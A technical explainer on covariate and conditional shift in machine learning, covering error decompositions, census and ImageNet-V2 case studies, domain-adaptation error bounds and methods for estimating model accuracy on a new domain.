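All of the checks so far need target labels, so someone without them can only consider how often the covariate-shift assumption has held in similar cases. In tabular data about people in different places, it often fails badly enough to matter. Data from one place over several years look more stable, and there is less evidence for images, text and graphs.

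### Splitting a rise in error

Most of this evidence comes from models that did worse on a target domain than on their source domain. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for estimating how much of the extra error comes from conditional shift. The method needs labels from both domains, but fewer target labels than training a new model would.

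Let $R_s(x)$ be the model's error rate at input $x$ when labels follow $p_s(y|x)$, and $R_t(x)$ the same for $p_t(y|x)$. The two can be compared only at inputs that both domains produce, so Cai and colleagues average them over a shared distribution,

$$p_{\text{sh}}(x) \propto \frac{p_s(x)\,p_t(x)}{p_s(x)+p_t(x)},$$

which is low wherever either domain has few cases. The rise in error is then

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{sh}}[R_s]-\mathbb{E}_s[R_s]\big)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{sh}}[R_t-R_s]+\big(\mathbb{E}_t[R_t]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{sh}}[R_t]\big).$$

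The middle term is the conditional shift. The other two come from changes in the inputs.

Suppose there are two types of input, A and B. Type A makes up 80% of the source and 20% of the target, and type B makes up the rest. The model's error rate on type A is 0.1 in both the source and the target. Its error rate on type B is 0.3 in the source and 0.4 in the target. The formula gives both types the same shared weight.

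| Mix of inputs | Labels | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Source (0.8, 0.2) | Source | 0.14 |
| Shared (0.5, 0.5) | Source | 0.20 |
| Shared (0.5, 0.5) | Target | 0.25 |
| Target (0.2, 0.8) | Target | 0.34 |

Error rises by 0.20, of which 0.05 comes from conditional shift and 0.06 + 0.09 from the change in inputs.

With real data, the weights come from a classifier trained to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers from each domain, each source case is weighted in proportion to its estimated probability of coming from the target, and each target case in proportion to its estimated probability of coming from the source. These probabilities never exceed 1, so a single case can't dominate as easily as it can with density ratios.

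If $p(y|x)$ had stayed the same, the target error would be 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26, which is 0.08 lower rather than 0.05. The two figures differ because the last term also uses target labels, and the second type of input is more common in the target than in the shared mix. Conditional shift therefore accounts for 25% of the rise when measured on the shared mix and 40% when measured on the target mix. Cai and colleagues tried other shared distributions and found that their qualitative conclusions changed little.

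Increases and decreases in error can also cancel out. If the target error on the first type were 0 instead of 0.1, the middle term would be zero even though $p(y|x)$ had changed for every input. A small middle term is therefore only weak evidence against conditional shift, although a large one is good evidence for it.

Inputs outside the overlap get no weight in the middle term. The measure by Chen and Xia, which pairs nearby source and target cases, is defined even when the domains share no inputs, but it then counts ordinary differences between inputs as conditional shift. Suppose $p(1|x) = x$ in both domains, all source inputs are at 0.2 and all target inputs are at 0.8. Their measure gives 0.6, although $p(y|x)$ is the same in both domains.

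Economists have split differences between groups in a similar way for decades, using the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Modern versions replace its linear model with a flexible one and are meant to attribute the difference to individual variables. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) shows that this attribution goes wrong whenever how the model is split into separate effects depends on the input distribution. For example, let the outcome be $x_1 x_2$ in both populations. A common definition of the effect of $x_1$ averages over $x_2$, so if the mean of $x_2$ doubles, the effect of $x_1$ appears to double, even though the relationship between the inputs and the outcome hasn't changed.

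### Tables from different places

The largest survey is by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They used five datasets, three from the American Community Survey (ACS), which the US Census Bureau runs, and two on traffic. They trained models in one state, city or year and tested them in others, then applied the method of Cai and colleagues to the drop in accuracy. These are the examples they highlight:

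| Source and target | Label | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico | Income above $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Moved house | 8.3 | 82% |
| New York City to Bogotá | Taxi ride over 30 minutes | 16.1 | 100% |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% |
| California to Oregon | Severe traffic accident | 21.6 | 60% |
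| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% |
| Younger to older Californians | Income above $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% |

The last row is a useful test of the method because the right answer is known to be 0%. Liu and colleagues created this shift by sampling people from one state according to age, which is one of the inputs, so $p(y|x)$ cannot have changed.

They chose the examples to show a range of shifts, so the wider count is more informative. Among pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, conditional shift caused over half of the drop in 87.2% and over 60% of it in 70.2%. (The paper's introduction says 80% instead of 87.2%, without explaining the difference.)

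It is unclear how many pairs these percentages describe. Liu and colleagues say that 169 pairs had such large drops, but they also give 169 as the number of possible pairs in their main settings, and no whole number of pairs out of 169 is 87.2%. Both percentages would fit if 47 pairs had large drops, with 41 above one half and 33 above 60% (94 or 141 pairs would also fit). The pairs are also not independent, since about 150 of the 169 have California, Mississippi or Nebraska as their source. If California's job market is unusual, that affects 50 comparisons at once.

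Selecting pairs with large drops probably also makes conditional shift look more common than it is. On five popular benchmarks that train on one demographic group and test on another, such as white men and non-white women, Liu and colleagues found that the source model did nearly as well on the target as a model trained on the target. They take this to mean that $p(y|x)$ largely transfers between those groups. That may be true, but a probability can move from 0.6 to 0.95 without changing the best prediction.

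In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) measured shifts in eight tabular datasets with yes/no labels, including hospital readmission, food stamps and diabetes. They used the mutual information $I(Y;D|X)$, which is how much the domain reveals about the label once the input is known. It is zero exactly when covariate shift holds.

Reddy and colleagues report values of about 2 for seven of the datasets, which is impossible. The domain can't reveal more about a yes/no label than the label itself contains, which is at most 1 bit, or 0.69 in natural units. More plausible values follow from their other estimates and the identity

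$$I(Y;D|X) = I(Y;D) + I(X;D|Y) - I(X;D).$$

This gives values from 0.02 for unemployment to 0.42 for public health insurance. All eight are positive, which agrees with their conclusion that conditional shift is present in every dataset. But in five of the eight, the conditional shift is smaller than the covariate shift, $I(X;D)$. The values are sums and differences of noisy estimates, so the smallest could really be zero.

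### Variables that nobody recorded

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause most conditional shift in tables. Let $c$ be a variable that affects the label but is not among the inputs, and suppose that $p(y|x,c)$ is the same in both domains. Then in domain $d$,

$$p_d(y|x) = \sum_c p(y|x,c)\,p_d(c|x).$$

$p(y|x)$ changes if the distribution of $c$ among people with the same $x$ is different in the target. Adding $c$ to the inputs fixes this, because only $p(x,c)$ then differs, which is covariate shift.

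Liu and colleagues looked for the people whose predicted incomes differed most between a model fitted to California and one fitted to Puerto Rico. These were mainly college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education. Such jobs depend on communication, but the income dataset did not include how well people speak English. When Liu and colleagues added this variable from the original census records, the loss of accuracy in moving from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

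Suppose, for example, that among people with a certain job and education, 60% of fluent English speakers and 30% of others earn above $50,000 in both California and Puerto Rico. If 90% of these people are fluent in California and 20% in Puerto Rico, the overall shares earning above $50,000 are 57% and 36%. With only job and education as features, p(y|x) differs by 21 points between the two places, but adding fluency as a feature removes the difference.

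Adding the same variable made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota, so the right variable to add depends on the target. The variable's values in the target must also occur in the source. If everyone in the California source data spoke fluent English, the data would contain no information about people who don't, and adding the variable would replace a conditional shift with a lack of overlap.

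Adding a variable that is informative about the label does not always reduce conditional shift, although Reddy and colleagues claim to prove that it does. Suppose two hidden traits are each present in half of all people. In the source the traits always occur together, and in the target each person has exactly one. One trait determines the label and the other determines the new variable. Without the new variable, each label has probability 1/2 in both domains, so $p(y|x)$ is stable. Adding the variable makes $p(y|x)$ change, because the label always equals the variable in the source and never does in the target.

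Still, extra variables seem to help in practice. Reddy and colleagues trained XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, first on only the variables they considered direct causes of the label and then on all available variables. Average accuracy rose from 81.2% to 85.2% on the source and from 69.9% to 77.0% on the target, so the gap narrowed from 11.3 to 8.2 points.

The missing variable can be the reason behind a recorded fact. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) found that a model moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay, got much worse for patients with many emergency visits. This makes sense because patients at safety-net hospitals go to emergency departments for different reasons than patients at academic hospitals, but the records show only how often they went.

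If nobody can supply the missing variable, a few target labels may partly make up for it. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote table rows as text and used a language model to turn them into features. Across 7,650 source–target pairs, these features alone did not reliably help, but models that used them adapted well with as few as 32 labelled target cases. Liu and colleagues also found that, in Puerto Rico, 250 labels from the group with the largest conditional shift improved accuracy more than 250 from the whole population.

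### Experiments repeated at many sites

*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) tests whether conditional shift disappears when researchers deliberately keep everything the same. It uses data from two projects in which laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, covering 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. The outcome of interest is usually the effect of a treatment, so the covariate-shift assumption here is that people with the same recorded characteristics, including age, gender, education, income and political views, respond in the same way at every site.

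For each pair of sites, Jin and colleagues used one site's data to predict the other's result, with an interval that should contain it 95% of the time. Intervals that assumed no difference between the sites contained it too rarely. Adjusting for recorded characteristics did not fix this and sometimes made it worse. The adjustment also did not reliably move estimates closer to the other site's result.

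Job-training experiments show the same pattern. Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (*Is it who you are or where you are?*, 2021) reweighted participants in welfare-to-work programmes so that every site had a similar mix of people. Any remaining variation in the programme's effect then reflects differences between the places, such as in the local job market. According to Jin and colleagues, the mix of people explained less than 10% of the variation in effect between sites.

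Yet Jin and colleagues also found that conditional shift was usually smaller than covariate shift when they measured both in standard deviations. The smaller shift can still have the larger effect on the result if covariates such as age and income barely predict the outcome. Suppose two sites differ by 0.3 standard deviations in the recorded covariates and by 0.1 in everything else. If the part of the outcome that depends on the covariates has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the rest has a standard deviation of 1, covariate shift changes the result by 0.03 and conditional shift changes it by 0.1.

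This pattern is useful without target labels, because covariate shift can be measured from the inputs alone. Jin and colleagues assumed that the standardised conditional shift was no larger than the covariate shift and widened their intervals to allow for it. The widened intervals contained the target's result about as often as they should, and were much shorter than worst-case intervals.

The pattern is not logically necessary, as targets A and B showed at the beginning. Jin and colleagues explain it with a model in which many small, random influences disturb recorded and unrecorded characteristics alike. The model is plausible for laboratories trying to copy one another, but Jin and colleagues warn that it may fail when the difference between studies is systematic, for example if one study recruits students and the next only middle-aged people.

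### Changes over time

In the table above, conditional shift caused only 13% of the drop in New York between 2010 and 2017, far less than in any of the moves between places. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) also found relatively few changes over time, at least in whole populations. It tested whether models built on past data were still the best available for predicting 242 medical outcomes between 2015 and 2020. Of the 1,010 combinations of outcome and date, 9.7% showed a population-wide shift.

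But 93.0% showed a shift in some sub-population. Searching many groups makes it more likely that one will appear to differ by chance, so this figure depends on how strictly the search controls false positives. If the figure is roughly right, a model can stay accurate on average for years while nearly always getting worse for some group.

Sudden events can also end a stable period, as the Brazilian credit records suggested when the pandemic began. And time can act differently in different places. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, give the example of a company whose customers become more likely to leave in some states and less likely in others. Neither covariate shift nor label shift describes this. They propose a weaker assumption, that only the labels and a few inputs $x_I$ shift, while the remaining inputs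 keep the same distribution given those:

$$p_s(x_{\text{rest}}|x_I,y) = p_t(x_{\text{rest}}|x_I,y).$$

In the example, $x_I$ is the customer's state. If the other inputs differ enough between customers who leave and customers who stay, unlabelled target data are enough to work out the new rates. On real shifts, this approach reduced the error in estimating a model's performance by up to 66% compared with standard methods. But this assumption, like covariate shift, cannot be confirmed without target labels.

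### Selection and labelling: the case of ImageNet-V2

The way people build a dataset can also change $p(y|x)$. Suppose two datasets start from the same pool of images with proposed labels, and dataset $d$ keeps an image $x$ with label $y$ with probability $a_d(x,y)$. Then

$$p_d(y|x) \propto p_{\text{pool}}(y|x)\,a_d(x,y).$$

$p(y|x)$ stays the same if $a_d$ depends only on the image, because $a_d$ then cancels, but it can change if $a_d$ also depends on the label. For example, a photograph of a monitor on a desk might appear in the pool with each label half the time. A strict dataset keeps "monitor" copies with probability 0.8 and "desk" copies with probability 0.2, so 80% of the copies it keeps are labelled "monitor". If a laxer dataset keeps "desk" copies with probability 0.6 and "monitor" copies still with 0.8, the share falls to 57%.

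ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was built with a filter of this kind. Its creators collected candidates from image search engines, asked several people whether each image matched its proposed label, and kept the images that most of them accepted. Recht and colleagues later repeated the procedure to make a new test set, ImageNet-V2, and matched it to the original on selection frequency, the share of people who accept an image's label. Models were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images.

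*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the drop to noise in the matching. With only about ten people judging each image, some poor matches get high scores by luck. Most new candidates came from an unfiltered pool with many poor matches, so a new image with a score of 70% was typically a worse match than an ImageNet image with the same score. In the paper's simplified model, with ten judges per image and one plausible setting for the pool, the new set resembles a mixture of 71% properly matched images and 29% unfiltered ones.

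Engstrom and colleagues had 40 people judge each image and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

The labelling rule also matters, because ImageNet gives each image one label but many images show several things. A model that answers "desk" for the photograph above is marked wrong if the official label is "monitor", although both are correct. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) relabelled ImageNet-V2 and found that only 51% of its images had exactly one valid label, while 24% had two and 24% had more. Models were consistently more accurate on the images with one. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) finds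 that ImageNet-V2 has more images with several labels than the original, and that this accounts for a substantial part of the drop in accuracy.

The two explanations may overlap, because people could be less willing to accept a label for an image that shows several things. We therefore can't simply add the two effects. We also can't tell from them how much of the drop is conditional shift, because more cluttered images change $p(x)$, while a different chance of keeping each label for the same image changes $p(y|x)$. Separating these changes would require repeated labelling of similar images under both procedures, and these studies measured accuracy instead.

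### Images, text, tables and graphs

Liu and colleagues expect less conditional shift in images and text than in tabular data. A person who labels a photograph usually looks only at the photograph, so the input contains nearly everything that determines the label. A row of census data contains only a small part of what determines someone's income. The argument is reasonable, but their survey includes only tabular data, so it does not test whether images and text shift less.

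The argument also depends on the label. It works for "is there a dog in this picture?" if both datasets define a dog the same way. It fails when the label depends on something outside the input, such as the reader of the mortgage newsletter. A medical scan labelled with what a radiologist sees is like the dog picture, but one labelled with whether the patient survived is more like the census row, because survival also depends on later treatment.

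None of these studies provides a count for text comparable to the one for tables. For graphs, there is only one pair, the citation networks, and its label agreement of 0.70 is consistent with either a stable or a changed $p(y|x)$. A paper's topic may also depend on the papers it cites. If so, leaving the links out of the input makes them a missing variable, like fluency in English, and this could change $p(y|x)$.

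## What a stable p(y|x) implies for error on the target

People usually check the covariate-shift assumption because they want a model to work on the target. A stable $p(y|x)$ rules out one cause of failure, but the model can still do badly for others. It can also do well even when $p(y|x)$ has changed.

### A bound from the two conditionals

Suppose a model's loss on each case lies between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. As in the error decomposition of the previous section, $R_s(x)$ and $R_t(x)$ are the model's average losses at input $x$ under the source's and the target's conditional. Then

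$$\text{err}_t = \mathbb{E}_t[R_t(x)] = \mathbb{E}_t[R_s(x)] + \mathbb{E}_t[R_t(x)-R_s(x)].$$

At any one input, $R_s$ and $R_t$ average the same loss over two label distributions. When the loss lies between 0 and 1, those averages can differ by no more than the total variation distance $d$ between the distributions. Therefore

$$\text{err}_t \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_t[R_s(x)] + \mathbb{E}_t\big[d\big(p_s(y|x),\,p_t(y|x)\big)\big].$$

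The term with $R_s$ is the error the model would have on target inputs if labels still followed the source's $p(y|x)$. Importance weighting can estimate this error without target labels. The term with $d$ is zero under covariate shift, and estimating it requires target labels.

In the hospital example used to introduce importance weighting, the weighted error was 15.5% and 70% of the target's patients were old. Suppose the source and target conditionals agree for young patients and differ by 0.1 for old ones. The average distance over the target's patients is then 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the target error is within 7 percentage points of the weighted error, between 8.5% and 22.5%.

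Like every comparison of conditionals, the bound requires overlap. Chen and Xia prove that, without overlap, an average of this kind can take any value.

### What label agreement leaves out

Label agreement estimates neither term. It is calculated without the model whose error we want to know. In the earlier example where label 1 has probability 0.6 in both domains, the votes nearly always agree, but every model is wrong at least 40% of the time. Agreement does not measure the distance between the conditionals either, as the pair with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.6 showed.

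The citation check also averages over the wrong inputs. The bound uses an average over the target alone, but the check pools both networks, so its average of 0.70 could combine 0.80 on Citationv1 papers with only 0.54 on DBLPv7 papers.

Accuracy can also exceed agreement, since Tai and colleagues' model labelled more than 75% of the papers correctly in both directions. When all the target labels are available, a more useful number is the share of DBLPv7 papers whose topic matches the vote of their Citationv1 neighbours, which is the target accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the source.

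### The standard bound

For their theory, Tai and colleagues start from a bound that is standard in research on domain adaptation. For a model $h$,

$$\text{err}_t(h) \;\le\; \text{err}_s(h) + 2K\,W + \varepsilon^*, \qquad \varepsilon^* = \min_{h'}\big[\text{err}_s(h')+\text{err}_t(h')\big].$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the source and target inputs, which is the average distance that points in one distribution have to move to match the other. $K$ limits how fast a model's output can change, so moving an input by a distance $r$ changes the output by at most $Kr$. The best joint error $\varepsilon^*$ is the lowest sum of source and target errors that a single allowed model can reach.

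The proof is short if the error is an average distance between outputs and labels. Let $h^*$ be the model that reaches $\varepsilon^*$.

1. On the target, the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the average difference between the two models' outputs.
2. That difference changes by at most $2K$ per unit of distance, because each model contributes $K$. Its target average is therefore at most $2KW$ above its source average.
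3. On the source, the average difference between the two models is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the bound as stated in the paper's appendix. The theorem in the main text appears to divide the last two terms by the number of source cases. The proof does not support that division, which would imply that collecting more source data makes any shift harmless.

$\varepsilon^*$ is the only quantity in the bound that requires target labels, and any effect of a changed $p(y|x)$ appears only there. In the counterexample with perfectly aligned features, $W$ is 0 and $\varepsilon^*$ is 1. But a stable $p(y|x)$ does not guarantee a small $\varepsilon^*$. If unavoidable noise makes every model wrong at least 10% of the time in each domain, $\varepsilon^*$ is at least 0.2, and it is larger if no allowed model fits both domains well.

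The bound is often too loose to be useful. A model whose output can rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 has a $K$ of at least 1. If the inputs have moved by 0.5 on average, $2KW$ is at least 1, and the bound doesn't rule out the model being wrong every time.

Chen and Xia replace $\varepsilon^*$ with something that people can estimate when they have labels from both domains. For absolute error, their bound is

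$$\text{err}_t(h) \;\le\; \text{err}_s(h) + K\,W + S,$$

where $S$ is their measure of conditional shift from paired source and target inputs. The factor of 2 disappears because the proof involves only one model.

One test of the bound used about 9,000 enzyme mutations from 180 enzyme families to predict a temperature at which each mutated enzyme changes state. A network learned from the 60 families that were easiest to fit, and each of the other 120 served as a target. The bound was generally just above the actual error and rose with it. On the PACS images, it was much looser but still followed the error within each training run.

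Chen and Xia attribute the large errors to conditional shift between enzyme families. They may be right, but enzyme families may overlap very little, and without overlap their measure can overstate conditional shift. Anyone who can compute $S$ also has the target labels needed to measure the target error directly, so the bound is more useful for explaining an error than for predicting one.

### A stable conditional and a large error

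Let the label be a number, with $y = x^2$ exactly in both domains, and let the source inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1. The least-squares line through the source data has slope

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(x,x^2)}{\text{Var}(x)} = \frac{1/12}{1/12} = 1$$

and intercept $1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6$, so it predicts $x - 1/6$. On the source it is never off by more than 1/6. At $x = 3$ it predicts 2.83, and the true label is 9.

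The conditional p(y|x) has not changed. Part of the error comes from misspecification, since no straight line fits the curve. Misspecification matters less where the domains overlap. If the target inputs are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, importance weighting gives the line $1.5x - 0.54$, which cuts the mean squared error on the target by a factor of 16.

At $x = 3$ there is no overlap, so weighting can't help, and a more flexible model might help but might not. A model with a squared term would predict 9, but a curve that follows $x^2$ up to $x = 1$ and then stays flat fits the source data equally well and predicts 1.

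A small overlap between source and target inputs is not much better than none. Suppose that 10 of a classifier's 10,000 held-out source cases resemble the target inputs. Importance weighting then gives those 10 cases nearly all the weight. If the classifier is wrong on 20% of such inputs, the estimate of its target error has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The estimate is therefore nearly useless, even though the covariate-shift assumption holds.

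### A changed conditional and the same best classifier

Now suppose label 1 has probability 0.95 at every input in the source and 0.6 in the target. The best classifier predicts 1 in both domains. Its error rises from 5% to 40%, the maximum the first bound allows (0.05 + 0.35).

Even so, no amount of target data would produce a better classifier from these inputs. The higher error comes from noisier labels in the target, so adaptation cannot reduce it.

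If the change goes the other way, from 0.6 to 0.95, the error falls from 40% to 5%. With enough data, a conditional two-sample test would reject in both cases, because it tests for any change in p(y|x), whether harmful or helpful.

However, the classifier's predicted probabilities are wrong in both cases. This matters to a doctor who treats only patients whose risk is above a certain level, even if the most likely diagnosis is the same in both hospitals.

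### The Blog and Pubmed results

The experiments of Tai and colleagues are a rough test of whether passing the check predicts good performance. They saw no noticeable change in $p(y|x)$ on their Blog plot, but their method, DFT, put only 39.43% of Blog2's bloggers and 43.87% of Blog1's in the right group. Random guessing would get about 17% right. On the two random halves of Pubmed, DFT got about 89% right.

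The history of the Blog data suggests that the plot did not miss a conditional shift. Tai and colleagues used the version produced by *Adversarial Deep Network Embedding for Cross-network Node Classification*, which reports that both networks come from one original network and have almost the same distributions. To make the task harder, the paper changed 30% of the 1s in each network's keyword lists to 0, and 30% of the 0s to 1. *Structure-Attribute Transformations with Markov Chain Boost Graph Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes the same procedure as a way to introduce a discrepancy between the domains.

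Applying the same random noise to two similar networks leaves them similar and mainly makes the keywords less informative in both. Measurements in *Revisiting, Benchmarking and Understanding Unsupervised Graph Domain Adaptation* fit this. The two Blog networks differ less than Citationv1 and DBLPv7 do in features (0.014 against 0.024), links (0.08 against 0.20) and label shares (0.25 against 1.6).

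The noise makes a blogger's nearest neighbours in the raw features close to random. Suppose two bloggers each have 50 of the 8,189 possible keywords. After the noise is added, each list contains about 2,480 keywords, of which 35 are real. The noisy lists differ in about 3,439 entries if the original lists were identical, and in about 3,455 if they had nothing in common. That gap of 16 is small next to the standard deviation of about 45 from the noise alone. The t-SNE plot could therefore hardly have shown a conditional shift even if there had been one.

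Weak features don't fully explain the result either, because other models do much better on the same pair. In *Graph Domain Adaptation Does Not End with Representation Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reran DFT and compared it with their own method, EviGDA. The table gives macro-F1, which averages a score over the six groups so that small groups count as much as large ones. Each cell shows Blog1 to Blog2, then the reverse. GCN is a standard graph network, here used without adaptation, and CDNE and ACDNE are earlier adaptation methods.

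| Model | Tai and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | *Adversarial Deep Network Embedding for Cross-network Node Classification* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | – | 22.0 / 23.1 | 47.9 / 46.3 |
| DFT | 37.1 / 38.9 | 47.3 / 51.8 | – |
| EviGDA | – | 50.9 / 53.0 | – |
| ACDNE | – | – | 66.0 / 63.5 |
| CDNE | – | – | 66.4 / 63.7 |

The GCN scores differ by a factor of two between studies, probably in part because the 2020 paper first compressed the keywords to 1,000 numbers with PCA, which removes some of the noise. EviGDA combines a graph model with a second model that uses only the keywords. Adding the second model raised the Blog scores by 10.6 points on average but the citation scores by only 0.05, so the graph model alone apparently missed some of the information in the bloggers' keywords.

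These scores range from 22 to 66 on data with the same pair of conditionals. A low score is therefore weak evidence of conditional shift until we know what the same model could achieve with target labels. To find out, one could train DFT on half of Blog2's labels and test it on the other half, then compare it with a DFT trained on equally many Blog1 labels and tested on the same bloggers. If both get about 40%, the problem is the features or the model. If the first gets 65% and the second still gets about 40%, the transfer lowers the score, but the cause could be conditional shift, misspecification or poor overlap. Tai and colleagues don't report this comparison.

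### Estimating target error from neighbours

If the covariate-shift assumption holds, a nearest-neighbour method can estimate target error without target labels or an explicit density ratio. It assigns each target input the model's loss on the nearest held-out source case, then averages these losses. For example, suppose the model was right on held-out source cases A and C and wrong on B, an error rate of 33%. If three of ten target inputs are nearest to A, five to B and two to C, the estimated target error is 50%.

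This amounts to importance weighting, where each source case's weight is the number of target inputs that have it as their nearest source case. Sharpnack (2019), in *Weak consistency of the 1-nearest neighbor measure with applications to missing data*, proves that the expected weight, suitably scaled, converges to the density ratio as the source sample grows, and that the resulting average converges to the true target average. The result requires overlap, but the ratio may be unbounded. For a loss between 0 and 1, it is enough that the ratio raised to some power greater than 1 has a finite average over the source.

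A variant, used by Portier and colleagues and covered in the discussion of smoothing bias, takes the neighbour's label instead of its loss and compares that label with the model's prediction at the target input. The two versions give similar results when neighbours are close, but can differ a lot when they are not. In the quadratic example, the nearest source case to $x = 3$ is near 1. Its absolute loss is about 0.17, which makes the model look accurate at $x = 3$. Comparing its label of about 1 with the prediction of 2.83 gives a loss of 1.83, which indicates a large error but is still far below the true loss of 6.17. Anyone who uses either version should report how far away the neighbours are.

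Source labels can also be incomplete. A hospital may have test results only for patients a doctor chose to test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* corrects for the missing labels and for covariate shift together, assuming that whether a label is missing depends only on recorded features. On intensive-care records, its estimates followed the true target error more closely than did those of methods that corrected for only one of the two.

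### Predicting accuracy from the model's outputs

Much recent work instead uses the model's predictions on unlabelled target inputs. Garg and colleagues, for example, choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases below it equals the source error rate. They then estimate the target error as the share of target cases below the same threshold.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compared ten such methods, including their own, on 18 sets of test images. Their method, FRAP, brings in a second model trained on a huge variety of images and captions. It rescales the second model's confidence to match the first's, averages the two sets of predicted probabilities with more weight on the more confident model, and scores how well the first model's prediction fits this average. A threshold then turns the scores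 into an error rate, as in Garg's method. These are some of the average differences between estimated and true error rates:

| Method | Average difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Agreement between models | 14.87 |
| Importance weighting | 13.76 |
| Average confidence | 12.30 |
| Confidence threshold (Garg and colleagues) | 8.45 |
| Confidence optimal transport with a threshold | 6.72 |
| FRAP | 6.53 |

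Importance weighting, the method that covariate shift justifies, did worse than nearly every other method, probably in large part because clean and corrupted photographs barely overlap. The best method also depends heavily on the data. On MNIST, FRAP was off by 12.4 points and plain average confidence by 2.0.

These results provide little evidence about what happens when $p(y|x)$ changes. Li and colleagues describe their setting as covariate shift, but require only that both domains have the same set of possible labels. Many of their targets are artificially corrupted images, and blurring a photograph of a dog does not change its label. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume a stable $p(y|x)$.

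Other recent methods also need assumptions. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) looks for the distribution that matches selected statistics of the target while staying closest to the source, and reports estimates of target error 30–70% better than competing methods. It would still give the same error estimate for the earlier targets A and B, since their inputs are identical. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) estimates accuracy from how confident a model's predictions are and how they are spread across classes, and notes that calibration methods often fail under shift.

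*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates a detector's error rate by comparing its outputs with the label shares in its training data. Most of the estimates are within 0.1 of the true error rate. Using the training label shares seems reasonable if targets remain about as common as in training, but it could mislead if they become much rarer.

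### Measuring the error directly

One can estimate the model's error on the target by running it on a random sample of labelled target cases and counting its mistakes. This works whether or not $p(y|x)$ has changed, and it doesn't require a density ratio or overlap between source and target inputs. For a true error rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points with 50 labels, 5.5 with 200 and 2.5 with 1,000.

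That compares well with the label-free methods. About 40 random target labels are enough to match FRAP's average error of 6.5 points, even when the model's true error rate is the hardest to estimate. Nine labels are enough to match importance weighting. Where labels cost a few dollars each, there seems to be little reason to rely on a label-free estimate alone. Such estimates make more sense when labels take years to arrive, as with long-term survival, or when someone has to monitor hundreds of targets at once.

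The sample has to be random. If doctors label only the clear cases, the measured error will be too low.

The same labels can also test the covariate-shift assumption through its effect on the model's error. In the hospital example, under the assumption, the model's error should be 15.5%. If the model is wrong on 54 of 200 target patients, its error is 27%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 21% to 33%. Either the conditional has changed or the weights are wrong, so the hospital should not trust the weighted estimate. Comparing predicted and measured errors separately for young and old patients would help to show which group accounts for the gap.
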